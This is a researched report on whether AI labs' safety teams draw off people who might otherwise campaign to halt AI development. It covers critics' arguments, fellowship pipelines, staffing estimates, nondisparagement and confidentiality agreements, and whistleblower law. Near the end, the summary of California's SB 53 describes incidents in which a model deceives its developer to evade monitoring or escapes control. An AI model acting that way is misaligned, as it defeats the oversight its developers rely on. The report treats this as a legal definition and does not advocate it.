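# Do AI companies' safety teams absorb people who would otherwise campaign to slow AI?

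## What the charge says and what must be true for it to hold

Frontier AI companies, or labs, build the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab's safety team is the staff whose job is to study, test for or reduce the dangers of its models. They might check whether a new model can help a novice make a weapon, try to train a model not to lie, or look for ways to understand how a model works internally. Many of them took the job because they think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction.

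Other people with the same fear campaign against the companies. Halt advocates want an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, usually by international agreement. PauseAI, a mostly volunteer network, holds protests and lobbies politicians. Holly Elmore, who founded its US branch, spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) in the online publication Transformer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked for about two decades on the theory of making advanced AI safe before it began arguing for a worldwide halt. ControlAI, which began in Britain, briefs legislators. Stop AI, a smaller group, prefers civil disobedience and has blockaded OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

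Some people who want AI to go slower don't want it to halt. A pause stops development for a time, a slowdown is any reduction in speed, and pacing means having the tools to control the speed. For example, a lab employee can favor pacing while opposing a halt.

Some advocates of halting AI accuse the labs' safety teams of taking people away from their movement. They say the labs hire the people most worried about AI, who might otherwise have become critics, organizers or allies of regulators, and that contracts, company shares and loyalty to colleagues then keep them quiet. In this report, "absorption" means the claimed effect that a job at a lab removes a person from public campaigning to slow AI.

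### The charge as its authors make it

Elmore made the charge most bluntly in early 2025, in an online exchange with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and whose movement has supplied many recruits to AI safety. She wrote that a job at a lab has a definite downside, "capture and NDA-walling." Capture here means coming to share the employer's outlook. An NDA, or nondisclosure agreement, is a contract that forbids revealing confidential information, so employees may be unable to share things campaigners would like to know. She added that so many effective altruists work at Anthropic that the company escapes scrutiny within the movement, and that attachment to "our player" makes it hard for others to support PauseAI.

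If Elmore is right about that last part, each hire also quiets friends and donors who have signed no agreement. She called it "poisoning the ability of their circles to oppose them."

Elmore argued partly by analogy. When she worked on wild animal welfare, she had looked into placing sympathetic people inside US agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, but some interviews and historical cases persuaded her that it was a bad idea. She predicted that one researcher in ten, "generously," would join a lab to help safety and succeed. One reader answered that people who took finance jobs in order to donate their pay seemed to have kept their values much more often than that, but admitted to having no data and added that a bank's aims at least do not conflict with a donor's. Both estimates are guesses and therefore weak evidence. Another objection was that a lab employee's worried friends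 also influence the employee. Elmore thought the two sides were far too unequal for that, with a few nonprofits and individuals facing some of the most valuable companies in the world.

She later stopped trying to persuade effective altruists and said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a lab, though they could still contact her for help leaving. One of the effective altruists who objected had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts.

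Joe Rogero's June 2025 essay for software engineers considering work at a lab has a section headed "You Will Be Assimilated." It describes institutional pressure that can distort "everything lab employees think, do, and say" and that also bends their choice of research. Much of the essay is about whether safety work at a lab does any good, and Rogero thinks most of it enables or excuses building ever larger models. The advice at the end is more relevant to absorption. Rogero calls it self-defeating to dismiss a global halt as unachievable, but few of the jobs he recommends are campaigning jobs. They are in policy and technical governance at places such as MIRI and the RAND Corporation, or in technical work at independent groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

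Remmelt Ellen made a related case the year before in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He gave four reasons, and only the one about competitive pressure concerns absorption. On that point, he wrote that managers can order staff onto work they never signed up for, and that long hours among people on the same payroll impair a person's judgment about safety. His other reasons were that safety methods cannot catch up with the growing complexity of the systems, that safety research contributes to products and new capabilities, and that it makes the labs look responsible.

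In the discussion under the post, Ellen took a position closer to Elmore's. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and lists lab jobs. Ellen said that if it stopped recommending those jobs, a whole community would realize it might have to start restricting the labs' work. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers.

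Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan of briefing lawmakers directly, makes a similar but broader charge in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Alfour lists where people who fear extinction from AI end up. Investors put money into Anthropic. Technical people join a lab's safety department or, if they worry about conflicts of interest, an outside evaluator. Policy people join think tanks that hardly ever mention extinction to politicians, and philanthropists fund any of these. Alfour's complaint, which doesn't involve contracts, shares or silencing, is that the community keeps coming up with respectable alternatives to telling the public and lawmakers plainly about the danger.

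Alfour's account supports the claim that people who could be campaigning are doing something else, but not the claim that the labs are what stops them. If anything, it weakens the second claim, because if he is right about the pull of respectable work, many of the same people would move to evaluators and think tanks if the safety teams closed. As evidence that campaigning would have been a better use of their time, he cites ControlAI, which briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and won the support of 112. A critic counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, looked up five, and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence.

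The newest appeal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, was gentler with those who stay, and granted that they have far more information and resources than the public does. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. That is a fair description of what capture is like for the person captured, and Bengio experienced it as a university professor. He wants the people who leave to help groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, so this appeal, like the earlier ones, would mostly send people into research.

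### Co-optation, exit and voice

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the standard sociological source for the idea that an organization can disarm its critics by taking them in. It studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency the US government created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. In the formal kind, outsiders get visible posts and a share of the administrative burden but no real power. In the informal kind, the organization quietly gives way to a group strong enough to hurt it. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organizations as sites of political struggle between interest groups. People who accuse AI labs of co-optation nearly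 always mean the formal kind, in which critics join the company and their opposition weakens. In Selznick's main case, however, the outsiders gained real power. The Authority let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies run its farm program, and they steered the agency's policies toward their own interests. Worried staff at a lab could in principle do the same, if they had something the company was afraid to lose.

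The other vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving, and it can make them speak up more, because they stay and still care. Hirschman described two traps that fit a safety team rather well. The people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, and the organization then loses their voice. And when an organization can do great public harm, its members may reason that the worse it gets, the more important it is to stay, since quitting would not protect them from what it does. He had in mind officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government, where colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters and discounted what they said. Hirschman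 also distinguished leaving quietly from resigning to fight the organization from outside. According to the halt advocates, lab jobs suppress public voice and the second kind of exit.

### Two complaints that sound similar, and the matter of intent

Ellen's four reasons show that absorption is easily confused with other objections to safety teams. One of these is that safety research improves the product. Rogero's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It began as safety research and made chatbots marketable. Even if all safety research had this effect, a researcher could do it on weekdays and march with PauseAI on Saturday, and the movement would have lost nobody. Conversely, someone whose research never helped any product might otherwise have been a good organizer.

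The other complaint is that a safety team improves the company's image with outsiders such as politicians, customers and job applicants. A senator might find a safety team reassuring even if none of the team's members had ever thought of joining a protest. Elmore's point about Anthropic escaping scrutiny could fall under either complaint. It describes an indirect form of absorption if would-be campaigners go easy on the company because friends work there, and an effect of image if strangers trust the company because of a published safety report.

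The charge can hold without anyone planning it, and Alfour says that no single person or group is behind the pattern he describes. A company may hire worried researchers simply because it wants to find dangerous behavior before its customers do. The researchers may then stay quiet, without being asked, to protect their salaries or influence they hope to use later. A sincere motive for hiring therefore does not refute the charge. A cynical memo from an executive would not prove it either, because the people hired might not have campaigned otherwise.

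### Five links that can each fail

Stripped of its rhetoric, the charge is a chain of claims about what happens to people:

1. Labs hire people who are seriously worried about AI.
2. Without the lab job, those people would have campaigned to slow it.
3. Once they have the job, they fall silent in public.
4. They gain too little influence inside the company to make up for the lost campaigning.
5. They stay silent after they leave.

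Hardly anyone disputes that labs hire people who are worried about AI. The number of such staff is the most campaigners the labs could have absorbed, but the actual number could be much lower. For example, if a hypothetical lab hires 100 worried people, 20 of whom would otherwise have campaigned, and half of those 20 don't campaign once hired, the movement loses 10 campaigners.

The claim that they would have campaigned looks like the weakest of the five. Nobody can directly observe what a person would have done had the lab job not existed. Elmore herself gave a reason to doubt the claim. When a reader complained that the people gloomiest about AI seem to ignore current technical research, she retorted that few technical safety people engage in advocacy either, and that they had not tried advocacy before settling on research. Another reader replied that technical people, including Bengio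 and his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had done most of the public advocacy that mattered. Elmore granted the point and explained that she had thought the discussion was about more ordinary members of the community. Her retort may well be right about them, and if it is, many of the people the labs hired were never likely to campaign.

A campaign to slow AI would have sympathizers to draw on. In one survey of users of effective altruism's online forum, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), 26% wanted some form of pause now, and another 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold came. But most people who favor a cause never organize for it. And if even Rogero and Bengio, who urge people to avoid or quit the labs, send them mainly to other research and policy jobs, then the likeliest alternative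 to a safety team is another job of that kind. Someone in such a job may be freer to speak, so a campaign could still lose something when that person joins a safety team instead, but less than if it lost an organizer.

Employees could stay silent for several reasons, each of which calls for different evidence. They may be bound by nondisclosure agreements, or by nondisparagement clauses, which forbid criticizing the company even with facts that are already public. They may also have a financial reason, since staff earn their shares by remaining employed (vesting), often with a minimum stay before they earn any (a cliff). Others hold back for reasons unrelated to contracts or shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could, in a passage Bengio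 quotes. After Coxon's resignation, however, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Endorsing a warning is much less than campaigning for a halt, but it still counts against the charge that the job silences people.

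The charge also assumes that safety staff gain little influence inside the company. This assumption differs from the others because the movement has lost its campaigners even if staff do gain real influence, though it may have got something better in return. Rogero thinks it hasn't, because to steer a lab from within, a person has to reach a position of influence, avoid capture, push the whole organization against its financial incentives and then survive the backlash. Elmore added that even fairly senior people in large organizations have almost no discretion.

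A reader who disagreed with Ellen argued for staying: if a worried person turns the job down, someone less worried takes it, and the rest of the staff become less worried too, since the beliefs of people who work together tend to converge. Insiders can also report suspected wrongdoing or danger to authorities, the board or the public, although Rogero doubts they will do so in time. Safety researchers also publish evidence that campaigners then use. Alfour's critic could find a speech by only one member of Parliament, who had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and Rogero credits the labs with landmark studies of their own. No one in these exchanges offers a way to weigh a published experiment against the loss of a potential organizer.

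Whether absorption is a loss or only a delay depends on what people do after they leave. A researcher who speaks out after three years at a lab has knowledge that an activist who never worked there would lack, and will probably be taken more seriously. The delay could still do harm if governments make the important decisions during those three years. The silence can end quickly, as Benton (2026) shows in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He published his criticism of the whole industry two weeks after leaving. He was due to join METR, the sort of independent evaluator that Alfour counts as another diversion from campaigning.

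## How people worried about AI come to work at AI companies

People who worry about AI usually get to a job at a lab through reading, a course or two, a fellowship and a job board. MATS is a fellowship that gives newcomers to AI safety research a mentor and a stipend for a few months. One graduate called it the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences," a long series of online essays on reasoning and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. After the reading, people join beginners' programs such as ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering, or SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which put them on small research projects.

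### Fellowships

Christopher Clay manually reviewed the profiles of 647 people who had joined one of nine late-stage fellowships, which could lead directly to a job. MATS was the largest, with 218 people, and GovAI, which works on AI governance, had 118. Only 12.4% of the 647 had done another fellowship first. Clay also found that 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA.

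The nine fellowships prepare people for technical research, policy work or, at Tarbell (21 fellows), journalism. None trains organizers. A graduate newly worried about AI can therefore find a mentor, an income and a next step in research or policy well before a lab offers them a job, while PauseAI runs mostly on volunteers. If campaigns lose potential recruits, they may lose many of them at this stage.

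Money does not seem to be the main attraction yet. MATS paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and 30% of the graduates who answered a later survey said they would have taken part without pay. MATS ran the survey in early to mid 2024 among people from its first four programs and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (roughly, making models pursue the intended goals, and containing them if they don't), 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making models more capable. Two more graduates in capabilities work replied too late to be counted.

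Those figures are probably a little flattering, since people whose careers have gone well may be more likely to answer a career survey. A bigger problem is that neither MATS nor Clay gives the share of fellows who join a lab's safety team, which is the number that matters most here. The 49% combines lab safety teams, nonprofits and startups. When a reader asked MATS for the lab figure alone, MATS answered that it was still researching where each person had ended up. Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs, but he left out anyone explicitly on a safety team. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as safety work.

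MATS also published nine graduates' career plans. They include graduate school, AI policy in the US government, several independent projects and a job at Anthropic, but no campaigning. This is weak evidence, because there are only nine plans and MATS selected them, but it is consistent with the suspicion that most of these people would be doing research anyway.

### Mentors, job boards and pay

Lab employees meet many of these people before the labs hire them. MATS reported that the most valuable mentors included several safety researchers at the big labs. An online tracker of AI safety papers attributes 42 papers primarily to Google DeepMind, but the company's researchers appear on 107 because they often mentor or co-write work that outsiders lead. One MATS graduate was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoping to do useful research that might inform company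 and government policy, gain experience at a lab, and save money.

Others find openings through the 80,000 Hours job board. The group's recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) is "it's complicated." The group favors safety research, information security and some policy roles, and advises against most others unless readers really trust the company's leadership. It warns that colleagues can change a person's mind for bad reasons, and that pay can make it hard to leave. It advises anyone who takes such a job to keep friends outside the company and stay ready to quit.

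Ellen complained, among other things, that job hunters could click straight from a listing on the board to the lab's own page without seeing any such warning. In 2024, after several safety staff had resigned from OpenAI, another critic asked the group to drop OpenAI from the board. The board's manager refused, but had limited the OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind carried a link to the review. The manager said that a listing was not an endorsement of a company, and that good people in these roles would help even if they lacked political power and came second to the staff building more capable models. The manager was defending the jobs for the work people do in them, while giving up most of the hope that safety staff will steer the company.

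The alternatives that 80,000 Hours lists include government institutes in the US and Britain, think tanks such as RAND, nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, university groups, and AI companies away from the frontier. It lists no campaign groups, although the review links to arguments for a pause. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. Critics of the pipeline can fairly cite this connection, though nothing in the advice shows that it had any influence. The more recent *What should you do next?*, also from 80,000 Hours, tells lab employees that they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and suggests that public messaging about AI may briefly be unusually effective. New readers therefore get more encouragement to speak publicly than those who arrived in 2024.

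AI companies pay far more than the other places safety researchers work. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The MATS stipend works out at $57,600 a year, though fellows also praised the free housing and food. 80,000 Hours notes that governments cannot match the companies' pay. Independent research often runs on short grants, which one MATS graduate found too stressful to continue with, and another called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome." The difference in pay can explain why someone leaves independent research for a lab, but it is much weaker evidence that the lab has hired someone who would otherwise have campaigned.

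### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed count of the field in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on the non-technical side, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had put the figures at 300 and 100. He found organizations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. Some of his entries were:

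| Organization | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | none listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | none listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| PauseAI | none listed | 20 |
| ControlAI | none listed | 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | none listed | 10 |
| MIRI | none listed after 2024 | 5 |

On these figures, the labs employed 110 people, about a tenth of the field. The nine groups that McAleese classed as advocacy employed 79 people in total, 35 of them at PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, which call for a halt.

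McAleese's numbers for the AI companies are almost certainly too low. When a commenter was surprised to see so few people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese explained that he had looked at the companies' published research and made an intuitive guess. He counted only teams working on safety full time, and granted that he might have missed people because the companies were growing so fast. People at two research centers also disagreed with his counts, in opposite directions. A researcher at a Cambridge center he had put at 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, while someone at a Berkeley center he had listed at 10 would have said 18.

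Olson (2026) made a rough but far higher estimate of safety staffing at the leading labs in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

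OpenAI can't plausibly have hired enough people between September and March to go from 25 safety staff to 200. The two counts must have used different definitions of safety work, and Mentat complains that the column's category has no clear definition. Replacing McAleese's figure with Olson's for the same labs would raise the labs' share of the field from about a tenth to a little over a quarter. With either figure, most people paid to work on AI safety work outside the labs, and the labs' safety teams have hundreds of people rather than thousands. Hundreds of people could still matter a great deal to a movement whose three main groups calling for a halt had about 35 staff.

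Demand for safety staff may soon grow. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) agreed with the White House to each form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is part of an accord that Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called nonbinding. The terms Reuters reported set no minimum team size, so a company that already has a safety team might meet them by giving existing staff new job titles. SpaceX would have to hire more people if Olson's count of xAI's safety staff is still roughly right. Auditors would presumably want many of the same people, so some would go to outside firms instead of the labs.

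### What recruits say for and against joining

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an online post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, gives the fullest version of a recruit's reasoning. The recruit argued that staff can study models that the public can't use yet, with far more computing power than a nonprofit has. An outsider has to hope that someone at the lab reads a paper, believes it and changes a system because of it, whereas an employee has a manager whose job includes making that case. The recruit also expected to learn how labs really make decisions, and to gain skills, contacts and money that would be useful later. A commenter thought that money and status were the main reasons and that people should admit it. The author replied that the post discussed both under career benefits.

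The same post concedes that changing a lab's priorities is "probably far harder than you think," and that an employee who admires PauseAI may struggle to say so in public. Some important research also starts outside the labs, such as AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered and the labs later took up. 80,000 Hours tells readers that the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. A recruit who follows either guide would therefore be joining mostly for the research, and would have little reason to expect influence inside the company to make up for lost campaigning.

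The post and 80,000 Hours differ on how replaceable a recruit is. According to the post, far more people want to join lab safety teams than the labs have room for, and the next candidate may be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours gives this argument little weight, because a job offer suggests that the company thinks the person is better than the next candidate, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that talent is short. Both could be right if many people apply but few are strong enough.

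The surplus of applicants suggests a way to test whether safety teams absorb would-be campaigners. If lab jobs keep worried people out of campaigning, rejected applicants should join campaigns more often than those who are hired. Neither MATS nor Clay reports what rejected applicants went on to do.

### Joe Carlsmith's move

The best-documented recruit is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He led the team that examined the beliefs about AI that guided its grants, and he wrote at length about how AI systems might seek power or deceive their makers. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

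Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He joined Anthropic anyway because he thought the work suited him unusually well, and because he had written about labs from a distance for years and wanted to see how they worked. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He didn't consider this judgment decisive, since a person can do good work at a harmful institution.

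On X, Elmore gave her verdict in one word: "Sellout." She called his explanation "grade A cope."

Carlsmith had tried to answer the argument behind that verdict. Critics say that people whose priority is restraining AI development should work outside the companies that would be restrained. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but wanted people working on safety methods as well, because a pause mostly provides time to develop them. Labs can also promote restraint themselves, he argued, by publishing evidence of danger or backing regulation, but he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing so at crippling cost to its business. He said he was "biting the bullet" in conceding that Anthropic might already employ too much of the field's talent, and that this could make people less willing to criticize it.

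A reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement, which several lab employees had signed, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support for it. Carlsmith said he supported the right kind of global ban but had got stuck on how much public support to require, and might still sign. He also accepted company shares, with some unease.

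The word "sellout" only partly fits Carlsmith. Before joining Anthropic, he did research and writing for a funder, so the movement to halt AI lost a possible ally of some standing, but probably not an organizer. As an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, he still published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that examines in detail how to hold development back. But he had admitted that working for a lab would change how the public received his views, and that informal pressure could discourage him from speaking at all.

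He agreed on terms with Anthropic before he started. He would need the company's approval to publish anything about his own work there. He could publish freely on everything else, including the risks of AI, if he made clear that he wasn't speaking for the company, and he would keep its communications staff informally updated. He said that if he found he couldn't write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

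## What contracts and whistleblower laws let staff say

Carlsmith's terms restricted what he could reveal about his own work but left him almost free to share his opinions. This matters because a campaign needs people who will argue in public at least as much as it needs secrets. Elmore's phrase "NDA-walling" is too broad, since the terms people call NDAs restrict different kinds of speech.

A safety researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement cannot reveal that an unreleased model failed a test, but can still use public facts to argue that the company is reckless or that governments should stop the whole industry. A nondisparagement clause would stop the researcher from calling the company reckless, even using public facts. Company press rules usually require staff to get approval before they talk to journalists, but these rules normally lapse when the job ends.

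Exact wording varies, but in their usual forms the restraints work roughly like this:

| Restraint | Revealing an unpublished test result | Criticizing the employer | Calling for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Barred | Allowed, using public facts | Allowed |
| Nondisparagement clause | Barred if it makes the company look bad | Barred | Allowed, unless it also criticizes the company |
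| Rules on the press | Needs approval | Needs approval if said to a journalist | May need approval if said to a journalist |

It is unclear whether a nondisparagement clause covers a call for a halt. A former employee who says "Governments should stop the development of superintelligence" disparages nobody in particular, but one who says "Every company building superintelligence is putting the public in danger" is including their old employer. A cautious person with a lot of money at stake might say neither.

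### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox on May 17, and Willison (2024) posted the passage on his blog the same day.

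Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring and later became a well-known forecaster of AI's dangers, had refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo estimated that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, and he decided before he had any reason to expect OpenAI to back down.

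Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the Vox report that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that its exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." A blog post, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, compared his statement with Piper's follow-up report, which makes the statement harder to accept. Piper had obtained incorporation papers for the entity that handled staff equity. Altman had signed them in April 2023, and they gave the company broad power to take shares back or block their sale. After one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead warned him that he might not be able to sell them.

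On May 23, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to its former staff that it was releasing most of them from their nondisparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI also promised its former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It told CNBC, in a statement that *OpenAI Fallout* quotes, that it would remove the clauses from its standard departure papers.

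This is the best evidence that a lab has used a contract to silence potential critics, but it's unclear how many people the contract silenced. Some signers may have felt badly constrained, and others may never have noticed the clause. Signers couldn't mention the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell a former employee with no complaints from one who was afraid to voice them. OpenAI imposed these terms on people who were leaving. The terms can therefore explain why former staff stayed quiet, but not why people go quiet when a lab hires them, unless current staff were already worrying about what they would have to sign. Most signers have been free of the terms since May 2024.

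### Anthropic's severance agreements, and what staff sign now

Anthropic also used nondisparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1 because it had come to think they conflicted with its mission. It had never tied them to vested equity, McCandlish wrote, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Someone who refused such a severance agreement would typically lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, a much weaker threat than OpenAI's.

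He also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point." Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade signers to mention them. In a follow-up in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish said Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. He said everyone could now disclose having signed one, whatever the agreement said, but Anthropic would still honor its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

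Labs rarely publish their employment contracts, so outsiders have to guess at some of what staff sign in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly committed to dropping nondisparagement from their standard terms, but both still enforce confidentiality. The most detailed public account of how confidentiality works for a prolific writer at Anthropic describes Carlsmith's arrangement.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but Meta has enforced a nondisparagement clause. In March 2025 it used a years-old severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir that attacked the company. She had not worked on AI safety, but a safety researcher whom Meta offered similar terms would have good reason to take them seriously.

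### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to the limits of ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts. In a passage quoted by the legal research institute LawAI, they wrote that many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated."

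They asked the companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Modest evidence suggests that the exit agreements were not the main obstacle to campaigning. If they had been, many people should have started to campaign after the release in May. The most visible early result was a letter with 13 signers, several of them anonymous, who wanted to be able to criticize their employers safely. The letter contained no request to slow AI down. The evidence is only modest because people may have had other reasons to stay quiet.

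The letter and the dispute over exit papers had more effect on legislators. According to LawAI, the exit papers helped persuade employees, commentators and lawmakers that AI staff needed a new law, which led to the federal bill described below.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which forbids companies to obstruct people who report to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to a whistleblower's reward and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The alleged restriction was more serious than a ban on criticism because it covered reports to the government. The complaint's clearest effect was in Congress,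 where Senator Chuck Grassley took up the issue. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for his bill.

### The OpenAI firings of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation, and that other staff will decide for themselves why it happened. The case is a poor test of the law because outsiders can't tell which account is right.

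A clearer conflict over confidentiality came around October 1, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some with an outside AI safety organization. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that neither the organization's name nor exactly what they had shared was public at the time, though Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

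The researchers, however, said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). On October 8 they posted a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. They argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies.

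Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, withheld judgment on whether the firings were fair but doubted they were illegal. Nolan quotes him as saying that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their own company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect people in the second group.

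The firings attracted political support for the researchers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. A dispute about three employees therefore became part of an argument for holding back development, even though nobody had shown that the employees were campaigning for that.

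### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the law defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this makes catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

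SB 53's definition of a covered employee seems to describe the work of a safety team. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but warns that a court could read the definition more narrowly, perhaps as covering only staff who handle catastrophic risks.

A covered employee may report, with reasonable cause, that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI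 notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

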